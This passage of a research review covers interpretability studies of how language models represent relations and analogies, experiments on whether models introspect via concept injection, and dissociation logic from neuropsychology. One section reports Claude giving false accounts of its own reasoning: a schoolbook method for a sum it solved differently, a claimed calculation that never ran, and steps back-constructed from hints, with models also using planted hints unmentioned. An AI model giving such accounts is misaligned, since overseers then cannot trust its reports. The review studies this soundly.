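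To find the heads responsible, the team used patching, which means copying activity from one run of a model into another. The sequences *cat pen cat* and *pen cat cat* both end in *cat*, but that last word repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. If a head's output at the last word represents only "cat", copying it between the two runs should make no difference. If it represents the word's role, the model should switch to the other rule's answer.

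Some heads did cause this switch, and the team identified three groups. Heads in early layers mark each word with its role, heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in late layers retrieve the word that has that role. The team then silenced heads by setting their output to zero. Silencing the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost nothing. When the team started with the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to silence nearly all of them to get the same effect.

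This is strong evidence that Llama processes the rule largely separately from the words. The separation is incomplete, since the heads in the first two groups still carried some information about the particular words. The relation is also very simple, because the model only has to detect that two words are the same.

### Two methods with the same score

A network can also get such puzzles right without representing roles. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on similar puzzles, which let them control every example. Taylor Webb also worked on the Llama study and the earlier comparison of GPT-3 with students.

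One experiment varied how many words always appeared in the same role. The researchers then swapped the network's internal pattern for one role with its pattern for the other and counted how often its answer switched. When any word could take any role, the answer switched 98% of the time. When every word had a fixed role, the answer almost never switched, although the network still scored close to 100% on ordinary test puzzles. It had apparently learned which words went with which role.

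An ordinary test could not have distinguished these networks. A test that reversed the words' roles exposed the shortcut in networks trained on only 100 words, but networks with larger vocabularies handled the reversal.

More varied training made the abstract method more likely. With 100 words, swapping the patterns changed 5% of answers when there were two rules and 95% when there were ten. Even simple networks without attention developed the abstract method when their training was varied enough. Some networks with small vocabularies started with a shortcut and switched to the abstract method much later.

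This partly answers how strongly prediction pushes a model towards shared structure instead of memorising, which Aaronson's argument about compression left open. In these small networks, the push was strong when the data were too varied for a shortcut to work. Large language models learn from very varied text, but that text covers some subjects far less than others, so a model could represent one relation abstractly and handle another with shortcuts.

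Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, found that analogy also needs more favourable conditions than other reasoning. They invented two sets of items with the same relations among them and trained small transformers to find each item's counterpart in the other set. The networks first memorised facts, then learned to chain two facts, and only later found counterparts they had not seen in training. When the data had too few kinds of relation, the networks learned to chain facts but never to make analogies. Gemma 2, a full-sized language model, showed similar internal signs when it solved such problems, but that evidence is mostly correlational.

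### Names and roles in a family tree

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) looked for the same separation in everyday relations. They gave a model the text "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and recorded its activity at each word. They did the same with a second family, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. Then, in the first family's text, they replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at "Eve" and asked the model who Eve's mother was.

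If the model stores a relationship as a label on a name, transplanting Eve's activity should bring the label "daughter of Daisy" with it. If the model stores the family's structure separately and attaches names to it, the transplant should only replace Beth's name with Eve's, and Eve's mother should be Alice.

The models answered as if she were Alice. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the text states that relationship at the second "Beth", which Qin and colleagues had not changed. Eve had evidently replaced Beth in the whole family, not just in one sentence.

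The name and the role combine in a simple way:

activity at a name ≈ pattern for the name + pattern for the role

If that is right, subtracting the activity for Beth in one role from the activity for Beth in another should cancel out "Beth" and leave only the difference between the roles. Adding this difference to the activity for one person and subtracting it from the activity for another should swap their roles, and in most of the tests it did. This is the parallelogram from the old theory of word pairs, but here it describes people the model has only just read about.

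Qin and colleagues tested 11 open models in 14 settings, including comparisons of age and networks of biological interactions. The separation appeared wherever a model could do the task, and larger models could still do the task when the names were random three-letter strings. The study shares an author, Jonathan Cohen, with the work on Llama's heads, but it used different tasks and a different method, so their agreement is meaningful. Like analogy, working out who is whose grandmother requires a structure that the model can fill with new names, though the task isn't itself an analogy.

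### The same relation in different formats

The puzzles about repeated words all had the same layout, so they could not show whether the heads depended on it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this in four Llama and Qwen models with seven relations, such as opposites and causes. Each relation appeared in English questions, questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

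A function vector is the combined output of the attention heads that contribute most to the right answer on a task. Adding it to a model's activity can make the model perform that task. For example, the function vector for opposites can make a model answer "slow" when given "fast". According to Yang and colleagues, the heads that produce function vectors are largely the same ones that determine which role comes next.

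Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose output stayed similar for the same relation across languages and formats. They called the combined output of these heads a concept vector. The two searches found different heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two top-20 lists had no heads in common, and the two top-50 lists had only one.

To compare the vectors, the team gave Llama a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Without help, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which continuation gained most when the team added a vector for opposites, in percentage points:

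| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French questions | Start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from the multiple-choice questions mainly made the model start its answer with a bracket, as it would on a multiple-choice test. The concept vector made the English opposite more likely every time. Across all the tests, function vectors had larger effects when the format matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

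So these models represent "opposite" independently of language and format, but the heads that contribute most to their answers encode the relation together with the format. The rule-finding heads in the Llama study may therefore be less abstract than they seemed.

It is unclear how much models rely on the purer concept vectors. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), the team's first study, reports that adding a function vector to a prompt without examples produced the right answer 58% of the time in the larger Llama model, compared with 2% for a concept vector. The concept heads may recognise a relation that other heads carry out, or they may be only a backup, and the team leaves both possibilities open.

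### Nordfors's silencing experiment

Opposites and family ties are narrow compared with Hofstadter's shadows, which link mountains, snow and war. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) studies patterns of that broader kind, such as the tipping point, where a small change past some threshold transforms a whole system. Tipping points occur in fields such as ecology, politics and cell biology. Nordfors calls these patterns archetypes and argues that a model stores each one once and applies it to many subjects.

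The experiment used Qwen3.8-27B and went like this:

1. Take a text that describes one pattern in one field, such as a tipping point in a legislature.
2. Ask the model to name the pattern and the subject, with a short explanation of each.
3. Silence the neurons that contribute most to the pattern, in every layer and at every token, and ask again.
4. Restore them, silence the neurons that contribute most to the subject, and ask again.
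5. As a control, silence at least as many neurons chosen at random.

The text about the legislature compared political gridlock to grains that either pour or jam. The model's answers were:

| Neurons silenced | Pattern | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Jamming transition | Political science |
| Tipping point | Metaphorical analogy | Political science |
| Politics and society | Glass transition | Physics of amorphous solids |

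Silencing the first set removed the pattern and kept the subject, and silencing the second did the reverse. This double dissociation is better evidence that pattern and subject are separate than either result would be alone. Nordfors gives 13 more examples, across four patterns in all. The same set of neurons for "spontaneous synchronisation", in which many separate rhythms come to share the same timing, worked on texts in English, Chinese and Japanese. Silencing random neurons made no difference.

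However, the paper's examples are selected cases in which silencing a pattern's neurons removed the pattern and left the subject intact. Nordfors ran the test on all of the specially written texts and acknowledges that silencing removed the pattern from most answers but left the subject intact less often. The paper gives no rates, so readers can't tell whether silencing removed only the pattern in nearly half of the tests or in just a few. It shows the reverse test, in which the subject disappears and the pattern remains, for only two texts.

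Nordfors is also the sole author and has not published the method for finding the neurons. Each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's 1.1 million, and most of them also contribute to other patterns and subjects. Silencing that many could easily damage more than one idea. When the model read a text about a collapsing ecosystem with its tipping-point neurons silenced, it named the pattern "The Dunning-Kruger Effect" and the subject "Ecological Nonsense". Nordfors counts the subject as preserved, but the model no longer recognised that the text made sense.

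Some of the other verdicts are debatable too. One text explains how a popular server for physics papers attracts ever more readers and authors. Normally the model called this "network effects". With the neurons for "winner takes all" silenced, it answered "self-feeding loop", which Nordfors counts as losing the pattern. The phrase comes from the text, so the model may have lost the general concept and copied the wording instead. But its explanation, that visibility attracts papers, which then increase visibility, still describes the pattern fairly well.

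The random control is weaker than it looks, because randomly chosen neurons probably matter less to the answer than neurons chosen for their large contribution. Silencing the neurons for a different archetype is a stricter test, and doing so on ten English texts left the original pattern in place. This is the paper's best evidence that the sets are specific. Nordfors has released the sets, texts and code, so others can repeat the silencing and count the failures, but they can't check how Nordfors found the neurons.

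Nordfors also suggests that this arrangement is the mechanism of a language model's intelligence. The experiment doesn't test that, since the model only had to name patterns. A better test would be to silence the tipping-point neurons and see whether the model could still use information about one collapse to predict another.

Nordfors's results are therefore a promising demonstration, but the main evidence that models store relations separately from subject matter comes from the more controlled studies, which support this for repetition, family ties and opposites. The separation is partial, because traces of the particular words or format remain and the same neurons serve many purposes.

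### Missing relations and unused ones

A model that can represent a relation may still fail to use it. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied such failures with word analogies like "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to what?" They kept only questions for which the model could name both authors when asked directly, so ignorance of the facts could not explain a wrong answer. They also removed questions the model could answer without the complete first pair, since it might have answered them just by associating *1984* with George Orwell.

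The team then inserted the model's internal activity into a new prompt that led the model to put the activity's content into words. If the activity at "Jane Austen" contained the relation, the model might complete this prompt with "author of". The activity contained information about the books and people whether the final answer was right or wrong, but the relation was much easier to find when the answer was right.

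Some errors therefore seem to come from a missing relation. To see how many, the team replaced the first pair in the failed questions with a pair that had worked elsewhere, such as another book and its author. Where that didn't help, they copied the activity at the second item (here, "Jane Austen") to the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy. The shares of all errors work out roughly as follows:

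| Model | Fixed by a new first pair | Fixed by copying activity to "as" | Not fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | 32% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma-7B | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 20% | 45% |

In the first group, the model had probably failed to extract the relation from the original pair. In the second, the information was already in the network but hadn't reached the place where the model needed it. People rarely have this second problem, because once they see the relation in a word analogy, they usually find it easy to apply. Lee and colleagues may have somewhat overestimated the size of the second group, since they tried many combinations of layers and reported the one that fixed the most errors. The models were also small and older, and they had to answer without writing out any steps.

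For stories, the team used a probe, a simple program trained to detect one kind of information in a network's activity. The probe classified whether two stories shared a structure or only similar words. Using activity from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B, it was right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

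A probe can also succeed for an uninteresting reason. McGovern and colleagues, whose work on proverbs came up earlier, also tested whether models could find parallel phrases in Latin sermons by Augustine, such as "satiety might thirst, strength might be weakened". On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a probe of a small Llama model scored 0.93, but the model itself scored only 0.18 when asked. The probe may have relied on little more than position, because parallel phrases usually stand close together and a program that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The gap between the probe's score and the model's therefore may not mean that the model had knowledge it couldn't use.

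The probe and the small model's answers both scored about 0.35 on the stories about proverbs, which are a better test of analogy. This result gives little sign of hidden knowledge about analogies, although a better probe might find some.

Opiełka and colleagues found a clearer mismatch in their first study, where Llama's concept vector sometimes matched the right relation even when the answer was wrong. Even this doesn't always mean the model failed to apply the relation, because a model can detect that a task is about opposites without having learned the opposite of a particular word.

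The same study found relations that seem to have no general representation. The team looked for heads that represented "next" and "previous" in the same way across weekdays, letters and other sequences. No head scored above 0.16, while the best head for verbal relations such as "opposite" scored 0.75 on the same measure. Yet Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 98% of simple questions such as which day follows Monday. It apparently handled familiar lists separately instead of using one general idea of "next".

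The lack of a general concept of "next" would explain why models did so badly on letter puzzles with reordered alphabets. Llama solved 35% of the team's letter puzzles with the ordinary alphabet and none with ten letters moved. The search could have missed a more complicated representation of "next", and nobody has published a similar search in GPT-5.4, which solved nearly all of its reordered puzzles. But if Llama has a general concept of "opposite" and none of "next", a model's ability to make analogies may depend on the relation.

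## Whether a model can detect its own internal states

Researchers can use the methods that show how a network makes an analogy to check what a model writes about itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with a simple addition problem that Claude 3.5 Haiku solved without writing out any steps. The model got the right answer but described its method incorrectly.

### A sum and its explanation

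According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude works on sums such as 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the total as near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the learned fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found a different one in the network. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations, but has to develop its own method for getting sums right in a single pass. Zhang's explanation of the mistake about 9.9 and 9.11 was similar.

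Claude did worse with the cosine of a large number, which it can't calculate internally. It reported running a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments that show a similar weakness in written reasoning, in which models used hints planted in the prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of cases.

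People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. But someone who is wrong about why they chose a pair of socks can still know that they are hungry. *In-Context Neurofeedback* gives hunger as an example of a state that people know without watching their own behaviour. Claude's false account of the sum therefore doesn't rule out access to other internal states. Testing for such access requires a state that the experimenter knows about but the text does not reveal.

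### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, created such states by adding them to the network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the first step is to find the pattern of activity for a concept such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activity just before it began to reply. Much of that activity would be the same for any word, so Lindsey subtracted the average for 100 other words:

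pattern for bread = activity for "Tell me about bread" − average activity for other words

The second step is to add this pattern while the model is doing something else. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Lindsey changed that list at one layer:

new activity = normal activity + strength × pattern for bread

The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the answer.

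An injection that continues during the answer also pushes the model to write about bread. After a sentence or two, the model could guess the injected concept from its own text, as any reader could. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injection, which it could have inferred from what it had just written.

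Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine Claude models tested, detecting about 20% of injections. That figure is for the best combination of layer and injection strength among the many Lindsey tried. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate could be up to 3%, at 95% confidence. The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed it. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it described a faint speck of dust as if it were there.

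Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Wrong answers did not increase on 20 questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Lindsey also told VentureBeat (*Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*) that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", since Claude had not been trained on the task and had to detect the injection within a single forward pass.

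### Disowning a word and thinking silently

In a second experiment, which didn't ask about injections, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually apologised and called it an accident.

Lindsey then injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity on the original sentence, before the planted reply. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own much more often, and made up a reason for having said it. Injecting a different word, or injecting bread after the reply, did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to judge whether a word was its own partly from its activity before the word.

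This experiment is closer to useful self-monitoring than the first, because the model compares what it wrote with an earlier internal state. But that state might not be an intention. The injected pattern may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" would look like a sensible reply whoever had written it. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't replaced the words, though it may have changed how the model understood them. Injection worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network, which was different from the best layer in the first experiment, so Opus 4.1 probably doesn't have one general mechanism for observing itself.

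A third experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey told the model to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely its activity matched the pattern for aquariums. The match was stronger than when the model was told *not* to think about aquariums, though even that instruction often produced a match slightly above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the last layer, so it hardly affected the sentence. All the models showed some control of this kind, but Lindsey points out that it may not require introspection, because a mechanism that prepares a model to write about a topic could produce the same activity.

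### Repeating the test on open models

Outside researchers cannot inject concepts into Claude, so the follow-up studies mostly use open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) used 500 concepts on the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

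| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

These rates are only roughly comparable. The Qwen and Llama figures leave out incoherent answers and use the best layer for each column, while the Gemma figures come from a weaker injection than the one that worked best for that model. Still, they show that the effect is not limited to Claude.

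The difference between the two middle columns matters more than the ranking. Naming the concept is easier to explain, because the injected pattern itself makes the model more likely to produce the right word. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports a test on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models that do not rely only on attention to carry information forward. The experimenters injected "lightning" and wrote the start of the answer themselves, up to "The thought is about the word". This supplied the "yes", so neither model had to detect anything. Both models ranked "lightning" as the most likely next word. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in one model and 25,338th in the other.

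Lederman and Mahowald argue that something similar happens even when a model says "yes" by itself. On their account, the model detects that something is unusual but can't identify it, so it names whatever word comes most easily. If it had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should be related to the right one, such as "toast" for "bread". Instead, 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, but made up only 21% of the total.

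Before the question, the model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". Lederman and Mahowald found that replacing this with the concept itself, such as "Bread", also affected detection and naming differently. At the layers where this helped Qwen most, it raised correct naming by 17.7 percentage points and detection by 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, correct naming fell sharply, as one would expect if most correct names come from the injection continuing to push the model towards a word.

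### Are the models just saying yes?

Lindsey found no general bias towards "yes" using control questions, but Lederman and Mahowald used questions that more closely resembled the test. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one of the better layers, it answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

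At these better layers, Qwen still reported its own injections more often than it answered "yes" to any of the absurd questions, so there seems to be a real effect on top of the bias. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in the small models it examined, a general shift towards "yes", regardless of the injected concept, fully explained the result. The LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy?* likewise argues that current open models react to the disturbance without reading their own state.

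One way around the problem is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* did this by injecting a concept at one of ten positions in the text and asking the model which position it was. All three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing, even when the position labels were shuffled. When the concept's name was written at one position and nothing was injected, the models seldom chose that position. So the internal disturbance itself must have guided the choice at least some of the time.

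### Information from earlier in the conversation

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether attention to earlier positions lets a model detect an injection that has already ended. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The words of the first exchange were fixed in advance, so the text gave no clue.

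When the model had only a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to just 0.3%. The team then added a document that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier activity and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

The team also estimated what the model would have answered if its processing had stopped at an earlier layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, before the last two or three layers sharply reduced it. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar drop in their models. A model that outputs "no" may therefore still contain a strong signal for "yes".

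The other results make it doubtful that the model did better because it had learned how introspection might work. The team varied both the document and the description of the experiment, and scored each combination by averaging the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers. The best combination, which scored 84%, paired meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. A false description saying that researchers had retrained the model's weights worked about as well as the true one. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered the score from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

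Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also disagree with Lederman and Mahowald about whether models can tell what the experimenters injected. They gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts and asked it to pick one. Under the best conditions it chose "programming" correctly almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". With the plain description, its choices carried 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept, and the explanatory document raised this to 1.05. (Perfect choices among nine equally likely concepts would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.)

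So the model did retain information about the particular concept. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish recognising an injected concept from merely being more inclined towards it. The model answered with a number rather than the concept's name, so it's less likely that the injection simply pushed it towards the word, but a leftover inclination towards the concept could still make one item on the list stand out.

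### The circuit and the training that produces it

Macar and colleagues traced how a "yes" arises in Gemma. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something in particular, and found two groups that matter:

1. Features in later layers push the model to answer "no" by default. The team calls these gates.
2. An injection activates other features in the layers just after it, which the team calls evidence carriers. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers.
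3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

The circuit responds to disturbances in many directions, which counts against the simpler explanation that some concept patterns happen to point in a direction that means "yes". To test that explanation, the team took pairs of concepts, subtracted one pattern from the other, and injected the difference and then its exact opposite. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two injections could cause a "yes". Among concepts that Gemma usually detected, both injections caused a "yes" for 23% of the pairs.

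Nobody had trained Gemma to detect injections, so the team looked for the stage of training that produced the ability. Before the training that turns it into a chatbot, Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish copies from each stage, allowed a closer comparison:

| Stage of OLMo's training | Correct reports minus false alarms |
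| --- | --- |
| Imitating good answers | −11.5 points |
| Choosing between pairs of answers | +9.8 points |

The second stage, direct preference optimization, trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same request. The comparison seems essential. Training on the better answers alone didn't produce the ability to detect injections, and neither did labelling the better answer at random. The subject matter was less important, since the ability still appeared when the team left out any one type of data. It remains unclear why choosing between ordinary answers should help a model detect injections.

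Later training may also hide the ability. Chatbots learn to deny having thoughts, and the team suspected that this suppressed some correct reports. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activity linked to refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding one trained set of numbers to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no meaningful increase in false alarms.

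The first change is good evidence that Gemma's ability is unreliable rather than missing, because removing a habit is unlikely to create a new skill. The second is weaker evidence, because the team trained those numbers for this task and may have taught Gemma a new skill.

### A sense that something is odd

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that an outsider couldn't infer from the input. The report must also come from a representation of those states as the model's own, which they call second-order computation.

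Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, showed the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but it may not have needed to read its own activity, because many of the sentences described right or wrong acts and the groups partly followed their meaning. Singh and colleagues found that a simple program could match the model using only the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. When they made the labels independent of meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label.

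Concept injection meets the first condition, because the input is the same with and without the injection. The dispute is about the second condition. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activity" and "my activity is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the model detected.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell injected concepts from other unusual states. They added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. This might make the model's state unusual without any injection. Four open models frequently called these trials injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. Their reports seem to respond to unusual states in general, rather than to injection specifically.

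This is good evidence that the models don't know why their state is unusual. But introspective access, in the sense used here, doesn't require knowing the cause. A passenger may not know whether the boat's motion or the wine caused the dizziness, but is still right about feeling dizzy. Similarly, a general signal that something is unusual can be a minimal form of introspective access.

Singh and colleagues would answer that a very simple program could do the same. If it printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, it would detect many injections, but nobody would say it was examining its own thoughts. Gemma's circuit has more parts but works on a similar principle. Lindsey also required the model to represent its own state, not merely put an impulse into words, but acknowledged that the experiments don't show this directly. So the critics are right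 that concept injection hasn't established introspection in the strong sense.

Ordinary training also may not encourage self-observation in models. According to *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, a model that seems to be getting better at recognising its own confusion may only be getting better at predicting whether a person would be confused in the same situation. Lindsey also points out that models never encounter injections in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose.

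### Views in late 2026 and the link to reasoning

In November, Quanta Magazine wrote in *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) that Lindsey's result "looked a lot like introspection". It added that researchers still disagree about human introspection, which some link closely to consciousness and others consider an elaborate illusion.

Derek Shiller was more sceptical a month later in *LLM Introspection* (2026). Shiller repeated many of the experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Other factors could explain much of what looked like introspection, although Shiller thought a definite conclusion was not yet possible. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine, so Shiller argued that those developers now need to show that their models differ from the ones tested.

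The evidence suggests that changing some models' internal activity sometimes causes them to make correct reports that nobody could have inferred from the text. These reports are unreliable and depend heavily on how the question is worded, and the models are better at reporting that something has changed than at identifying what. The models Lindsey tested are also more than a year old, and the published results for Claude Opus 4.1 don't show how well Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

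Injections are artificial, so it matters whether the same mechanisms also report states that arise naturally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. After models were trained to report on their own activity, the components that detect anomalies also helped to report the models' natural signals. The paper leaves open whether another model could have learned to make the same reports from outside.

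None of these studies shows that better introspective access makes a model reason better. The closest evidence of a link is in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each tied to a word. Claude can report these patterns when asked what it is thinking about, change them on request, and use them to work on a problem without writing anything down. But Claude might use them just as well if it could not report them, the way it adds 36 and 59 without being able to say how.

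Some internal monitoring affects how well a model answers. Anthropic's 2025 work found that Claude's default response is that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known names suppresses that default and Claude answers. If the name is familiar but Claude has no other information about the person, the same feature can still suppress the default, and Claude makes up an answer.

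Like the circuit that Macar and colleagues found, this one has a default "no" that other features can suppress. It may also cause Claude to give false answers confidently. Lindsey notes that the mechanism that recognises a name appears to be separate from the one that retrieves the associated facts, so Claude may answer or decline without checking whether it can retrieve those facts.

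## How to test which capability is absent

A wrong answer doesn't identify the ability that failed, because almost every task requires several. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, for example, which psychologists use to measure mental flexibility, the player matches cards by shape, colour or number without knowing which of these counts. The player learns only whether each match was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave the test to ten models. When the weaker models saw pictures of the cards, they made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, either drifting away from it or going back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. This looks like poor self-monitoring, but a model that misread the colour of a card could make some of the same errors.

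Haznitrama and colleagues therefore separate failures of basic skills, such as reading a picture, from failures of the ability under test. In another of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and shouldn't reopen an empty one. Naming a box that doesn't exist counts as a failure of basic skills, and reopening an empty box counts as a failure to keep track. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. The text only made the state of the game easier to read, so poor vision explains the jump at least as well as the team's conclusion that models struggle to work with information they already have.

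A correct answer can be misleading too. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that strengths can hide weaknesses. A model with no lasting memory may seem to have one if its context can hold a whole software project, and a search tool can hide poor recall of facts. A model may also have an ability but not use it, as when Claude knew a search algorithm but didn't apply it to Sotala's sliding puzzle.

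### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they try to work out what a brain injury has damaged. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies traces their standard method to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed temporal lobe damage that impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch.

This single dissociation is weak evidence that sight and touch depend on different parts of the brain. The visual task may be more vulnerable, so damage affects it first. Karl Lashley had found a similar effect in rats. Rats that lost more than 15% of their cortex, wherever the damage was, had serious trouble running a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler one after losing as much as 50%.

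Teuber therefore looked for a second patient who had damage elsewhere and showed the reverse pattern, with impaired touch and intact sight. Together the two patients make a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example from language, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a short proof of why the reverse pattern matters. Suppose that scores on two tasks, *C* and *D*, both depend on a single quantity *p*, such as general capacity:

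*C* = *f*(*p*) and *D* = *g*(*p*), where neither score ever falls when *p* rises

If the second patient does better than the first on *C* but worse on *D*, the second must have both more and less of *p* than the first. This is impossible, so no single quantity of this kind explains both patients' results.

The proof rules out a single quantity, but not a single mechanism. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to copy strings of eight binary digits. There was one exception: if the first four digits were all the same, the network had to flip the last three. The network had one hidden layer and no separate part for the exceptions. Even so, removing single connections produced both patterns:

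| Connection removed | Errors on ordinary strings | Errors on exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From input 1 to hidden unit 3 | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| From input 2 to hidden unit 4 | 41.5% | 0.0% |

A few connections in the network had a large influence on the output but no identifiable function of their own. Someone who saw only these errors might wrongly conclude that the network had one module for the rule and another for the exceptions. The effect may be rarer in larger networks, where single connections matter less. Davies seems right that a double dissociation supports separate components when they are the best available explanation, but never proves that they exist.

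### Patients and models

According to Davies, using patients to learn how healthy minds work depends on three assumptions: the mind has partly independent components, damage can remove components but not add them, and all healthy people have the same components.

Language models make part of this work much easier, because a researcher can silence some of a model's neurons, test it, restore them exactly and then silence others, so one model can take the place of both patients. But two models from different companies may do the same task in different ways, which makes it risky to generalise from one to the other. A model that lacks an ability has also usually failed to learn it rather than lost it. It may have learned a workaround during training, which could hide the gap on most tests.

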